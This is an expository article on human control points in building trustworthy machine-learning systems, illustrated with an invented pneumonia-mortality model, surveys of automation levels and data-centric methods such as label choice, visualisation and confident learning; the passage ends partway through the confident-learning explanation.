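# Where People Can Intervene in Building Trustworthy AI: Control Points in Data, Models and Evaluation

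## What a control point is, and what makes an AI system trustworthy

Many AI systems make predictions, such as whether a patient will survive an illness or a borrower will repay a loan. People usually build these systems by gathering records of past cases and running a training program that searches them for patterns, rather than by writing the prediction rules by hand. The program produces a model, a procedure that takes the facts of a new case and returns an answer. The sequence of steps from a problem and some data to a working system is called a *pipeline*.

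At almost every step of a pipeline, a person can inspect what the earlier steps produced and then change it, approve it or stop the work. A step where this is possible is a *control point*. The *level of involvement* is how much of the step the person does or decides. For example, an analyst may check ten thousand records one by one, skim a summary produced by software, or leave the checking to a program. Researchers have developed scales of automation to grade this level.

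### From a problem to a system in use

Someone first has to decide what the model should predict. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict each patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. The recorded outcome for each past patient, died or survived, is the *label*, which the model learns to predict. Labels often stand in for something that nobody measured. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the examples of "arrested" as a stand-in for crime and a doctor's prescription of pain medication as a stand-in for pain. Whoever picks the label decides, before training starts, what will count as a correct answer.

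Next, people collect the data, choosing which patients to include and which facts about them to keep. Each fact is a *feature*, or input variable. The pneumonia records had 46 features, from age and heart rate to blood tests and signs on a chest X-ray. Then someone prepares the data by putting values into the same units and format, deciding how to handle missing values, and dividing the patients into two sets. The model learns from the *training set* (9,847 patients in the pneumonia project). Developers do not use the *test set* (the other 4,352) until the end, because a score on patients the model was trained on would show little about how it will do on new ones. They often hold back some of the training data as well, to compare candidate models.

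Training is mostly arithmetic. The program looks for a function *f* that makes the average of *J*(*f*(*x*), *y*) as small as it can, where *x* is a patient's features, *y* is the label, and *J* is a penalty for getting the answer wrong. People still choose the type of model, its settings and the penalty. The average is taken over the patients in the training set, who may differ from next year's patients.

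Some of the resulting models, such as a list of rules or a small decision tree, are short enough to read. A model that a person can follow directly is an *interpretable model*. A large neural network is a *black box*, meaning nobody can follow its working by looking at it. For black boxes, people use separate methods after training to produce a *post-hoc explanation*, such as a ranking of the features by how much each contributed to the predictions. Projects can skip explanation more easily than any other step. The outline by Suresh and Guttag has no separate stage for it and mentions interpretability only as something a model may need once it is in service.

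Evaluation means running the model on the test set and counting its mistakes. The count is reliable only if certain assumptions hold, and *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) spells these out. The labels must be right, the test cases must resemble the real ones, and the world must not have changed much since people collected the data. The score must also measure what users need from the system. This is hard because even fairness alone has several formal measures, and no solution satisfies all of them.

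Finally, people make decisions about how to use the system. A predicted risk of 12 percent does not determine who gets a bed, so someone must set the cut-off. There may also be *human oversight*, in which someone watches the system and can override it or switch it off. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) name three arrangements for oversight, and *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) describes how they differ. With a *human in the loop*, a person takes part in every decision cycle of the system. With a *human on the loop*, a person supervises and steps in only when needed. With a *human in command*, people set the conditions under which the system may operate, and decide how to evaluate it and what sanctions to apply.

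The "loop" in these phrases originally meant a machine's cycle of measuring and adjusting. Methnani and colleagues extend it to the system's whole life because development also consists of human decisions. They also warn that a person's presence alone does not ensure control. The person may have too little information to judge, or may control one component but not the one that matters. This warning applies to every step of the pipeline and is relevant to any law that requires oversight.

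### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trust* is a person's willingness to rely on a system. *Trustworthiness* is the set of properties of the system that would justify relying on it, though people often use the two words interchangeably.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a trustworthy system should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven requirements. People must be able to oversee the system and make their own informed decisions. The system must be safe and technically sound, handle personal data carefully, and be transparent. It must not discriminate unfairly, it should benefit society and the environment, and someone must be accountable for what it does. For a medical prediction model, the debate is largely about whether its predictions mean what doctors take them to mean (validity), whether they stay accurate when conditions change (robustness), whether they serve some patients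 worse than others (fairness), and whether anyone answers for the result (accountability). A model can have some of these properties and lack others, so Jacovi and colleagues call a model trustworthy only with respect to a "contract", a statement of something it is supposed to do. For example, a model may be trustworthy for ranking patients by risk but not for treating two groups of them equally.

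Suppose a hospital gives its risk model a cleaner dashboard, and doctors start following the model's predictions more often. Their trust has increased, but the model makes the same mistakes as before, so it is no more trustworthy as a predictor. Jacovi and colleagues, who also use the example of a polished interface, call this kind of trust *unwarranted* because making the model worse would not reduce it. To detect it, they propose measuring how much people trust the system, secretly making the model worse or better, and then measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

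Experiments show a gap between how accurate people think an AI system is and how accurate it is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to judge from a chatbot's explanation how likely its answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident even where the extra length did not improve accuracy. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, have long been overtaken, but the finding is about the readers. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, kept a system's accuracy at exactly 80 percent through three rounds of work. When the task was finding faces in photographs, 107 participants on average rated the system less accurate in the third round than in the first. When the task was sorting textbook passages into history and computer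 science, two other groups, of 144 and 94 people, thought the system had improved.

People can also trust a system less than it deserves and ignore a tool that would have helped them. The right level is *calibrated trust*, which *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), following the researchers Lee and See, describes as confidence that matches what the system can and cannot do. People who trust a system too much risk *over-reliance*, which means accepting an output that is wrong.

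Trustworthiness is harder to measure than trust, which can be surveyed fairly easily. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of articles from two AI ethics conferences, notes that there is no ground truth for how much trustworthiness a given performance or explainability score represents. In practice, people tend to argue about trustworthiness one fault at a time, so it helps to have examples of faults.

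### An invented hospital model with five faults

In an invented example, a group of four hospitals wants to predict whether patients who arrive with pneumonia will die. Doctors will use the prediction to decide who needs a bed and who can recover at home. The group pools the records of 20,000 past patients, trains a model on 14,000 of them and tests it on the remaining 6,000. The model's score is excellent, but it has five faults, each of which closely resembles one found in real medical data.

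One of the four hospitals records body temperature in Fahrenheit, the others use Celsius, and nobody wrote down the unit. In the combined data, a feverish patient at 39 appears almost sixty degrees colder than a healthy one at 98.6. A similar mix-up occurred in OneFlorida, a network that pools hospital data. *Assessing the practice of data quality evaluation in a national clinical data research network* reports that some partners sent patients' heights in centimetres instead of the inches the common format required, which made the average patient implausibly tall. Software doesn't always catch such errors. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, some record systems reject a body temperature above 45 °C, while others accept any number.

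The label is also wrong for some patients. It comes from a form that staff fill in at discharge, so a patient who goes home and dies three days later counts as a survivor. In *Early post-discharge mortality in CAP*, Glöckner, Pletz and colleagues (2022) followed pneumonia patients in central Europe for 30 days after they left hospital. Of the 476 deaths up to that point, 126 (26 percent) came after discharge. Many of those patients died during a second hospital stay, so a record of the first stay would not show their deaths.

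The third fault makes the model look better than it is. One of its features is a code for the last ward the patient stayed in. Patients who recover usually move to an ordinary ward before going home, whereas many of those who die do so in intensive care. An intensive-care code therefore reveals the likely outcome, but it does not exist yet when the patient arrives, which is when doctors need the prediction. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed how much such information can inflate a model's score. They trained models to predict death in hospital using only diagnostic billing codes, which hospitals finalise after discharge. The best model scored 0.976 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means ranking every patient who died above every patient who survived. The codes that helped predict death included "brain death". Of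 92 published models that predicted events within a single hospital stay, 37 used diagnostic billing codes.

The fourth problem is that the model has learned that asthmatic patients are *less* likely to die of pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues recount how a real system learned the same thing in the 1990s. The pattern was true of the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without that treatment their risk is much higher, so a model that marks them as safe to send home would take away the care that kept them alive. Caruana has since told the medical journal NCMJ that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen patterns like this, which are statistically true but wrong for the purpose.

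Last, the model misses more deaths in a smaller group of patients, who make up 5 percent of the records. It flags 55 of every 100 patients who die in this group, compared with 80 of every 100 among the others. If both groups die at the same rate, the overall figure is still about 79, which doesn't reveal the gap. Careful sampling would not have been enough to prevent this. Suresh and Guttag point out that when a group is 5 percent of the population, even a perfectly representative sample is likely to leave a model less reliable for that group, because the sample contains so few of its members.

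The excellent test score is not a reason to trust the model, because the 6,000 test patients came from the same pool as the other 14,000. Their records contain the same unlabelled thermometer readings, discharge forms and ward codes, so the model does well on them partly because of its faults.

### Where should limited human time go?

Suppose the hospital group can spare one chest physician for forty hours. The physician could plot the data and question the label, agree on formats with the other hospitals, study which features the model uses, read a simpler model line by line, devise harder tests, or oversee the system once it is running. Forty hours will not cover all of this. Spreading people across every step also has a drawback, as Methnani and colleagues note that requiring human input at each decision creates bottlenecks.

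Intervening at the wrong step can be a waste of time. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with a made-up engineer whose smile detector works badly for women. The engineer collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague sees the same symptom in a hiring model, which rates women too low, and also collects more data on women, but the model doesn't improve. The problem is in its labels, which are human ratings of candidates, and more data only adds more of the same ratings.

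The argument is partly about where faults begin and partly about where people can recognise them, which may be somewhere else. The asthma pattern began in how hospitals treated patients, years before anyone trained a model, but people found it when they read a rule. Some researchers would put the physician at the start of the pipeline, before errors spread. Others would wait until there is a model to read or test, because only then can anyone tell which oddities in the data affect its predictions. Still others would have machines do much of the checking, or would have the law require people at every stage. If the physician has forty hours and the model has five faults, at which control points should the physician spend those hours?

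## How the stages and levels of human involvement have been mapped

A hospital with forty hours of a physician's time available for building an AI system would want to know all the places where the physician could help. Researchers have drawn several maps of these places, mostly in survey articles that sort hundreds of papers into categories. Some maps show where in the pipeline people intervene. Others rate how much people decide at those points, or list the properties of trustworthiness that might improve.

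### Where people step in

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues (2023) reviewed 410 articles on making AI systems understandable. They sorted the methods into four groups: explaining the data, building a model that people can read, explaining a black box after training, and assessing explanations. Methods in the last group check whether an explanation is good, which is different from testing the system. A hospital could rate its model's explanations highly without knowing how many deaths the model misses. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that a popular tool for highlighting the parts of an image a neural network relied on cannot guarantee that the network is fit for medical diagnosis.

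*A Review on Human–AI Interaction in Machine Learning* (Maadi, Akbarzadeh Khorshidi and Aickelin, 2021) groups what people do into three stages. In the data stage, people supply examples, label them and correct errors. In the modelling stage, they choose features, add their own rules, adjust settings and pick between models. In the evaluation and refinement stage, they judge the output and, if they don't like it, go back to change the data or the model.

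These stages overlap in practice. One project in the review counted cells in microscope images. A program labelled the images, and experts accepted or rejected each result. The accepted images became training data for a neural network, which then tried the rejected ones. Whenever the experts accepted the network's answer, that image was added to the training data too. By accepting or rejecting each result, the experts were both evaluating outputs and choosing data.

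Neither map includes the person who decides what to predict, or the doctor who overrules a prediction. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2021) describes a longer pipeline, with ten stages and 43 smaller tasks. It starts with gathering requirements and formulating the problem. The next five stages are acquiring data, preparing it, engineering features (turning raw data into useful inputs), training the model, and verifying it with the people who asked for it. The last four are deploying the model, monitoring it, refining it on new data, and making decisions with it.

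Another map comes from research on visualisation, the use of interactive charts to inspect data and models. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2020), in *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models*, divided the reasons to trust or distrust a model into five levels: the raw data, the processed data, the learning method, the particular model it produced, and the evaluation together with users' expectations. They drew on 200 papers and a questionnaire answered by 27 people with machine learning experience. One respondent had worked with Parkinson's patients who wore wrist sensors. The researchers could not easily see how the data had been produced, so their model counted movements from activities such as cutting grass as tremor.

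When a problem touches several levels, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues assign it to the earliest, because faults accumulate along the pipeline. The tremor problem would therefore belong to the raw data, even if an analyst first noticed it in the model's output. The scheme is less useful for studying trustworthiness, because the survey uses "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably and its fifth level includes both agreement among colleagues and validation of results. Charts that make analysts more comfortable can therefore fall into the same category as charts that expose faults.

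A later count in *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Chatzimparmpas, 2025) sorts 542 visualisation techniques by the part of the pipeline they address. Of these, 363 deal with the output, 156 with the model and 120 with the input (some count more than once). Only 21 address whether data collection was transparent. In the invented hospital model, by contrast, the thermometer units, the missing deaths and the ward code were all problems in the data. The count shows where researchers have built tools, which may depend as much on what is easy to build as on where people are needed. Of the 542 techniques, 196 (36 percent) came with no evaluation, a smaller share than in the earlier survey.

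### How much people decide

The best-known scale of automation comes from work on undersea robots. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels for sharing control between an operator and a computer. At the lowest level, the operator does everything. At one level in between, the computer only suggests an action. At a higher one, it carries out the action if the operator approves, and at a higher one still, it does so unless the operator objects in time. At the highest level, the computer acts alone and ignores the operator.

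In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out that one system can use a different level of automation for each of four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hospital might let software collect every test result and estimate every patient's risk, while a doctor still decides who gets a bed.

Those scales were for operating a machine. *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) proposed one for building models with automated machine learning (AutoML), which is software that chooses and tunes models with little human help. Its seven levels are defined by which tasks the software takes over. At level 0, people write the learning program themselves. Levels 1 to 3 cover training a model and searching among alternatives. Level 4 adds constructing features, and level 5 adds constructing labels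 and training examples. Constructing these is harder than it sounds because someone forecasting engine failures in "inclement weather", for example, must first define "inclement" in terms a program can compute. Level 6 adds formulating the problem and recommending what to do with the results. Karmaker and colleagues listed no system at that level.

More automation takes work away from data scientists but may give domain experts, such as doctors, more control. Karmaker and colleagues describe the *data scientist* as someone who understands machine learning but knows little about the field where people will use it. The *domain expert* knows the field but little about machine learning. Up to level 3, domain experts have no direct access to the tools and must wait for the data scientist to report back. At the higher levels, they can use the software themselves.

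Wang and colleagues graded each stage of the pipeline separately, using five levels:

- L0, no automation: a person does the task.
- L1, human-directed automation: the person chooses the method and settings, and the software runs them.
- L2, system-suggested and human-directed automation: the software proposes a method and settings, and the person approves or changes them before anything runs.
- L3, system-directed automation: the software goes ahead and reports its progress, and the person can intervene at any time.
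- L4, full automation: the software decides and runs everything, with no person involved.

The step from L2 to L3 matters most for oversight because L3 no longer requires someone to agree before anything happens, so a person who isn't paying attention has in effect agreed to everything.

The newest scale is for *data agents*, systems built on large language models that do data work such as cleaning, combining and analysing records. In *A Survey of Data Agents*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) objected that people used the term for anything from a simple question-answering tool to a sophisticated autonomous system. This led users to expect too much and left it unclear who was to blame for failures. The car industry had the same problem with "self-driving", and its engineers' society, SAE, responded by defining six levels that divide responsibility between driver and machine. Zhu and colleagues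 adapted this approach for data agents.

Their scale distinguishes designing a pipeline from running it. Designing takes a task, the data, and the available databases and tools, and produces a pipeline. Running applies that pipeline to the data, using the same databases and tools, to produce an output. At L0, a person does both. An L1 agent answers questions and drafts code, but a person has to apply and check its suggestions. An L2 agent runs particular tasks within a pipeline that a person designed, reacting to results as it goes. An L3 agent also designs the pipeline, and people supervise. An L4 agent works without supervision and looks for problems to work on. An L5 agent would invent new methods.

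*Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, February 2026) described the leading systems as "Proto-L3". These systems could assemble multi-step workflows, but typically in restricted settings with tools that people had selected.

On this scale, accountability passes to the agent along with the work. At L4, Zhu and colleagues write, people "delegate full responsibility and become onlookers". But an agent's abilities cannot determine who should answer for its mistakes. If an unsupervised agent merges two hospitals' temperature columns wrongly and a patient dies, the family will want a person or an organisation to answer for it. Zhu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the operator or the vendor is liable when an agent fails at something beyond its abilities.

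A level number means little without the name of its scale, because so many scales are in use. "Level 3" can mean software that trains models and searches among alternatives in a single process (Karmaker), any step that software runs but a person may interrupt (Wang), or an agent that designs the whole pipeline (Zhu).

Two systems at the same level can also require very different input from people. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) reviews 134 studies and classifies systems partly by how detailed the person's input is and when it arrives. In its example from emergency triage, a physician might accept or reject the urgency that a model suggests, or edit the weight it gives to particular symptoms. The detailed correction gives the system more to learn from, but takes longer and requires more concentration. Timing matters because a doctor who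 must confirm each decision can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient, while one who reviews old cases once a month can only help to prevent later ones.

### How much automation data workers wanted

Wang and colleagues also surveyed people about the level of automation they currently used, and the level they would prefer, for each stage they had worked on. In May 2020 they posted the survey in five data science chat channels at a multinational IT company and asked their contacts there to pass it on. Of the 239 people who responded, 217 had worked on a data science project, and 75 of those finished the survey. The researchers also analysed the partial answers.

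Most were working at L0 and wanted more help. Averaged over the stages, 42 percent preferred L2, where the software suggests and the person decides. Another 22 percent preferred L3, and 14 percent wanted full automation.

Respondents in every role wanted requirement gathering to stay fairly manual, and they wanted the most automation in feature engineering, model building and deployment. Full automation was most popular for deployment, though even there it was not the top choice. Respondents also rated how much they would need to know about an automated step, such as how it works, why it produced a given result, and how confident it is. They rated confidence highest. They wanted the most explanation in feature engineering and deployment, which were also among the stages they most wanted to automate.

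Preferences also differed by role. Data scientists mostly chose L2 or L3, while domain experts and non-technical staff generally wanted L3 or L4. Wang and colleagues suggest that domain experts do not need to control model building, whose details they do not understand, but would object if software took over the requirements, where they contribute their knowledge. The asthma pattern does not fit this view well, because recognizing that the rule is dangerous takes medical knowledge, and nobody can examine the rule until a model has been built.

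The survey is too limited to support the paper's conclusion that end-to-end AutoML systems "should always have human-in-the-loop". It recorded the preferences of volunteers at one company, about two-thirds of whom stopped before the end, and it did not compare the models that people produce at different levels. Some respondents may also have been protecting their jobs, which the paper acknowledges automation could threaten.

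The survey is also old. In 2020, AutoML tools mostly built models and did little to prepare data or monitor a system in use. Respondents had not worked with agents that can write and run an analysis themselves. Wang and colleagues expected full automation to be years, if not decades, away, but warned that their findings might change as people adopted the technology.

### Which properties could gain, and who acts

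The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). The system should work correctly and consistently (valid and reliable), avoid endangering people (safe), and withstand attacks and mishaps (secure and resilient). People should be able to find out about the system and hold someone responsible for it (accountable and transparent), and to understand how it works and what its output means (explainable and interpretable). It should also protect personal data (privacy-enhanced) and manage harmful bias (fair). NIST is now revising the framework that contains this list.

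The European Commission's seven requirements for trustworthy AI include human oversight, so adding a supervisor makes a system more trustworthy almost by definition. NIST's list does not include oversight, so it remains an open question under that list whether a supervisor makes a system more trustworthy.

The *Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) at the University of California, Berkeley, is much more detailed. It arranges 150 properties by stage of a system's life and connects them to NIST's framework. Its author, Jessica Newman, drew on papers, policy documents, interviews and an expert workshop, according to the trade news service Knowledgespeak. Jimenez, who built a browsable version, lists 12 properties under deployment, 21 under operation and monitoring, and 15 under the people who use the system or are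 affected by it. These 48 properties, nearly a third of the list, concern a part of the system's life that the maps by Ali and colleagues and Maadi and colleagues leave out.

The table below sets control points against NIST's characteristics. The pairings rest on what a person can change at each point, not on experiments.

| Control point | What a person can do | Who usually acts | Characteristics that could gain most |
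|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and label | Decide what to predict and what counts as a correct answer | Domain expert and data scientist | Valid and reliable; fair |
| Choosing and correcting data | Decide whose records to include, plot them, fix errors | Data scientist, with a domain expert for odd values | Valid and reliable; fair; privacy-enhanced |
| Formats and documentation | Agree on units and record where the data came from | Data scientist and the staff who enter the data | Valid and reliable; accountable and transparent |
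| Feature importance | See which features the model relies on and remove suspect ones | Data scientist, ideally with a domain expert | Explainable and interpretable; valid and reliable |
| Readable model | Read the rules and edit the wrong ones | Domain expert and data scientist | Explainable and interpretable; safe |
| Evaluation | Design tests, compare groups, refuse to release the system | Data scientist or outside tester | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; fair |
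| Use and monitoring | Override a prediction, report harm, switch the system off | Domain expert and affected person | Safe; accountable and transparent; fair |

Domain experts, such as doctors, are often missing when they could be most useful, because they tend to leave a project shortly before there is a model to inspect. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, expert data scientists reported taking part in every stage, while domain experts worked mostly on requirements and data preparation. Karmaker and colleagues also found that domain experts have minimal access to feature engineering and training.

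Affected people have even less of a role. The six roles in Wang's scheme range from expert data scientists to managers and support staff, but exclude patients and borrowers. The Berkeley taxonomy does include such people. According to Jimenez, they can monitor the system's effects, seek to have harm reduced and advocate for their rights. Most of this comes late, so a patient whom the hospital wrongly sent home can complain but had no chance to question the label.

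The right person to involve also depends on the task. Maadi and colleagues describe a system that learned to tell benign from malignant breast tumours using scores that clinicians gave to ultrasound images. It was more accurate with experts' scores than with interns' scores. For one language task, however, labels from four non-experts were about as good as those from one expert.

### Whether an intervention works

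A map of the steps where people can act does not show whether acting there does any good. The surveys offer little evidence on that, and some of what they count as success is doubtful. In the projects that Maadi and colleagues reviewed, people's satisfaction with the result was the most important subjective measure and a common reason to stop refining a model, but satisfaction is a sign that people trust a model rather than that it is trustworthy.

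Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) say in *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* that the performance of machine learning models is generally unpredictable, so it is uncertain which kind of human intervention will help most. Different researchers have concentrated on different parts of the pipeline.

An intervention can also make things worse. The questionnaire by Chatzimparmpas and colleagues drew a warning that people who steer a model's training by watching charts may "fish" for the result they want, which would undermine the statistics. Suppose the physician spends the forty hours adjusting the hospital's model, checking its score on the 6,000 test patients after each change and keeping whatever raises it. The score will go up, but those patients will no longer be a fair test, because the physician used them to choose the changes.

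## The case for choosing, viewing and correcting the data

Supporters of *data-centric AI* would tell the physician to leave the model's settings alone and work on the patient records. The best known is Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research lab. According to MIT Sloan's *Why it's time for 'data-centric artificial intelligence'*, Ng argues that good learning algorithms are now widely available, so developers should spend more time on the data. That work matters most in places like hospitals and factories, which often have few examples to learn from. If a factory has made only fifty defective phones, a few wrong labels can spoil the training set.

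In a talk published by Scale AI, Ng describes a steel plant where two people had been labelling defects differently. A member of Ng's team noticed and suggested that they label them the same way, and the plant solved in two days a problem that had lasted for months. Ng heads a company that sells software for this work, so he has an interest in such stories.

According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), the movement's main change is that developers repeatedly revise the dataset instead of the model. An MIT course teaches a version of this in four steps, described in MIT CSAIL's *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI*. Developers explore the data and fix basic problems, train a first model, use that model to find more problems in the data, and only then try other kinds of model. The course warns students that they may be tempted to skip the third step and shouldn't.

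Much of the evidence that neglected data causes trouble comes from interviews. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who were building AI for fields such as health, farming, credit and wildlife conservation. Of these, 23 worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. They found that 92 percent of the participants had experienced at least one *data cascade*, in which a problem with the data causes growing damage in later steps, and 45.3 percent had experienced two or more in a single project.

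The most common cause, which affected 54.7 percent of participants, was that the physical world was messier than the training data. For example, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed when the images had specks of dust on them. The second was developers' lack of knowledge of the field (43.4 percent). One team built a model to predict where poachers would strike, but patrollers said the locations were wrong, and the team's data was missing most past attacks. The third was conflicting incentives (32.1 percent). A health worker in India had stopped collecting data carefully because the pay was the same either way. The fourth was poor documentation (20.8 percent).

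These figures show that data problems are common, but not that most faults begin with the data. The interviewers asked mainly about data and relied on what people remembered. Early inspection would also miss some of the most common cascades, which happen when a camera moves or a regulation changes after release. Those took up to two or three years to appear. Even so, Sambasivan and colleagues concluded that developers could often have avoided cascades by intervening early.

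### Choosing the label

A label can be accurate and still be the wrong thing to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that picked patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, the program automatically put forward patients with risk scores in the top 3 percent and prompted doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

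The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with measures of their health. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the gap disappeared. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

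Race was not one of the program's features. The bias came from the label, which was the patient's medical costs in the following year. The score was a nearly unbiased prediction of costs, because Black and White patients with the same score later had about the same costs. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they had more trouble getting care and were treated differently when they got it. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

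To test this, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their labels. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
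| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from costs to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, though the model became worse at finding expensive patients. The program's manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the label combined health and costs, with everything else unchanged, the excess fell by 84 percent to 7,758.

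The doctors who later decided whom to enrol corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2 percent. This suggests that changing the label would have corrected far more of the bias than asking doctors to review the scores, although administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the figures don't reflect the doctors' judgment alone.

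The study also shows the limits of working on data alone. The cost figures themselves were not unusual, and predicting costs was standard practice in the industry. The researchers found the fault by comparing a finished model's scores with patients' health, which its developers had not used as the label.

### Viewing the data

After choosing a label, people can look at the records. Summary statistics are not enough. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small datasets, each with eleven points and two variables. They have almost the same means, variances, correlation and best-fitting straight line, but they look different when plotted. The first is a loose cloud around the line, the second is a smooth curve, the third is a straight line with one stray point, and the fourth is a vertical stack with one point away from it. Each statistic reduces all the points to one number,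 and many arrangements of points produce the same number.

The simplest plot is a *histogram*, which splits the range of one feature into intervals and draws a bar for the number of records in each. A histogram of body temperature in the hospital data would have humps near 38 and 100, because one of the four hospitals used Fahrenheit. If the hospitals were the same size, the average would be about 53, which is clearly wrong but doesn't show why.

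A *scatterplot* draws each record as a point, using one feature for the horizontal position and another for the vertical. It can reveal an adult who is 190 centimetres tall and weighs 30 kilograms, even though neither value is impossible by itself. But the 46 features in the pneumonia study by Caruana and colleagues form 1,035 pairs, and checking each pair for two minutes would take almost 35 of the physician's forty hours.

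*Parallel coordinates* show many features at once. Each feature has its own vertical axis, and each patient is a line that crosses every axis at that patient's value. If the analyst colours the lines by outcome, many of the lines for patients who died will pass through "intensive care" on the axis for the last ward, the feature that reveals the outcome. However, 20,000 lines overlap too much to tell apart unless the analyst filters them, and relationships between distant axes are hard to see.

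A *projection* reduces all the features to two dimensions. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the directions in which the records vary most. If *x* is a patient's list of feature values, each measured from its average, PCA finds the list of weights *w* that maximises the variance of *w*·*x*, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. It then finds a second direction, at right angles to the first, with the most remaining variance. The patient's positions along these two directions are the coordinates on the plot. *t-SNE* is designed to keep similar records close together. It converts the distances between records into probabilities that they are neighbours, then moves the points on the plot until the distances between them give similar probabilities.

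Both methods can mislead. PCA may plot two distinct groups on top of each other if they differ along a direction with little overall variance, and a feature with large values will dominate unless the analyst rescales it. In a t-SNE plot, the size of a cluster and the gaps between clusters may mean very little, and some settings produce clusters from random noise. Chatzimparmpas gives a similar warning and describes t-viSNE, a tool that helps analysts judge which regions of a plot to trust. Misleading projections could affect a lot of work, since 294 of the 542 visualisation techniques in that survey use scatterplots or projections, compared with 174 for histograms and 73 for parallel coordinates.

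Another approach is to pick a few real records for a person to read. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, proposed choosing *prototypes*, which together represent the dataset well, and *criticisms*, which are records that the prototypes represent badly. Their method needs a measure of similarity between records, *k*, that is high for records that are nearly the same and close to zero for very different ones. It adds prototypes one at a time, always choosing the record that brings the set of prototypes closest to the whole dataset. For each record *x*, it then calculates:

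(average of *k* between *x* and all records) − (average of *k* between *x* and the prototypes)

If the result is far from zero, records like *x* are underrepresented or overrepresented among the prototypes. The method picks its criticisms from these records, avoiding ones that are too similar to each other. In the hospital data, a prototype might be an 80-year-old with heart failure and a typical fever, and a criticism might be a patient with a temperature of 101.3. The physician could read fifty such records in an afternoon.

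Some tools let analysts change the data while they look at it. Chatzimparmpas describes HardVis, a tool for data in which one outcome is much rarer than another, as death is among pneumonia patients. Analysts compare nine projections to sort the records into four types, depending on how many of a record's nearest neighbours share its label. The software suggests which records with the common outcome to remove and which with the rare outcome to supplement with extra examples, and the analyst confirms or rejects the suggestions. AI experts who assessed the tool questioned how well it would scale.

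A record labelled "survived" in the middle of a cluster of deaths could be an error or a lucky patient, so someone needs to check it before removing it. Patients from small groups can look like outliers too. In *The Data Centric AI Approach*, Ng advises developers to throw out noisy examples. If the hospital group did that carelessly, its model could miss even more deaths in the smaller group of patients.

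Plots help only if analysts notice what is odd about them, and missing data is especially easy to overlook. A chart of the hospital's deaths by day would look normal to anyone who didn't ask about deaths after discharge.

### Correcting the labels

Confident learning finds labels that are probably wrong, so that people don't have to check every record. The method starts with a model that gives each record a probability for every possible label (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019, *Confident Learning*). The model must not have been trained on the record it is predicting, because it might otherwise reproduce the recorded label. The hospital group could split its records into five parts, train on four and make predictions for the fifth, then repeat this with each part held out in turn until every record has a prediction.

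Each class *j* then gets its own threshold, *t*(*j*). This is the average probability that the model gave to class *j* among the records that carry that label:

*t*(*j*) = (sum of *p*(*j*; *x*) over all records *x* with label *j*) ÷ (number of records with label *j*)

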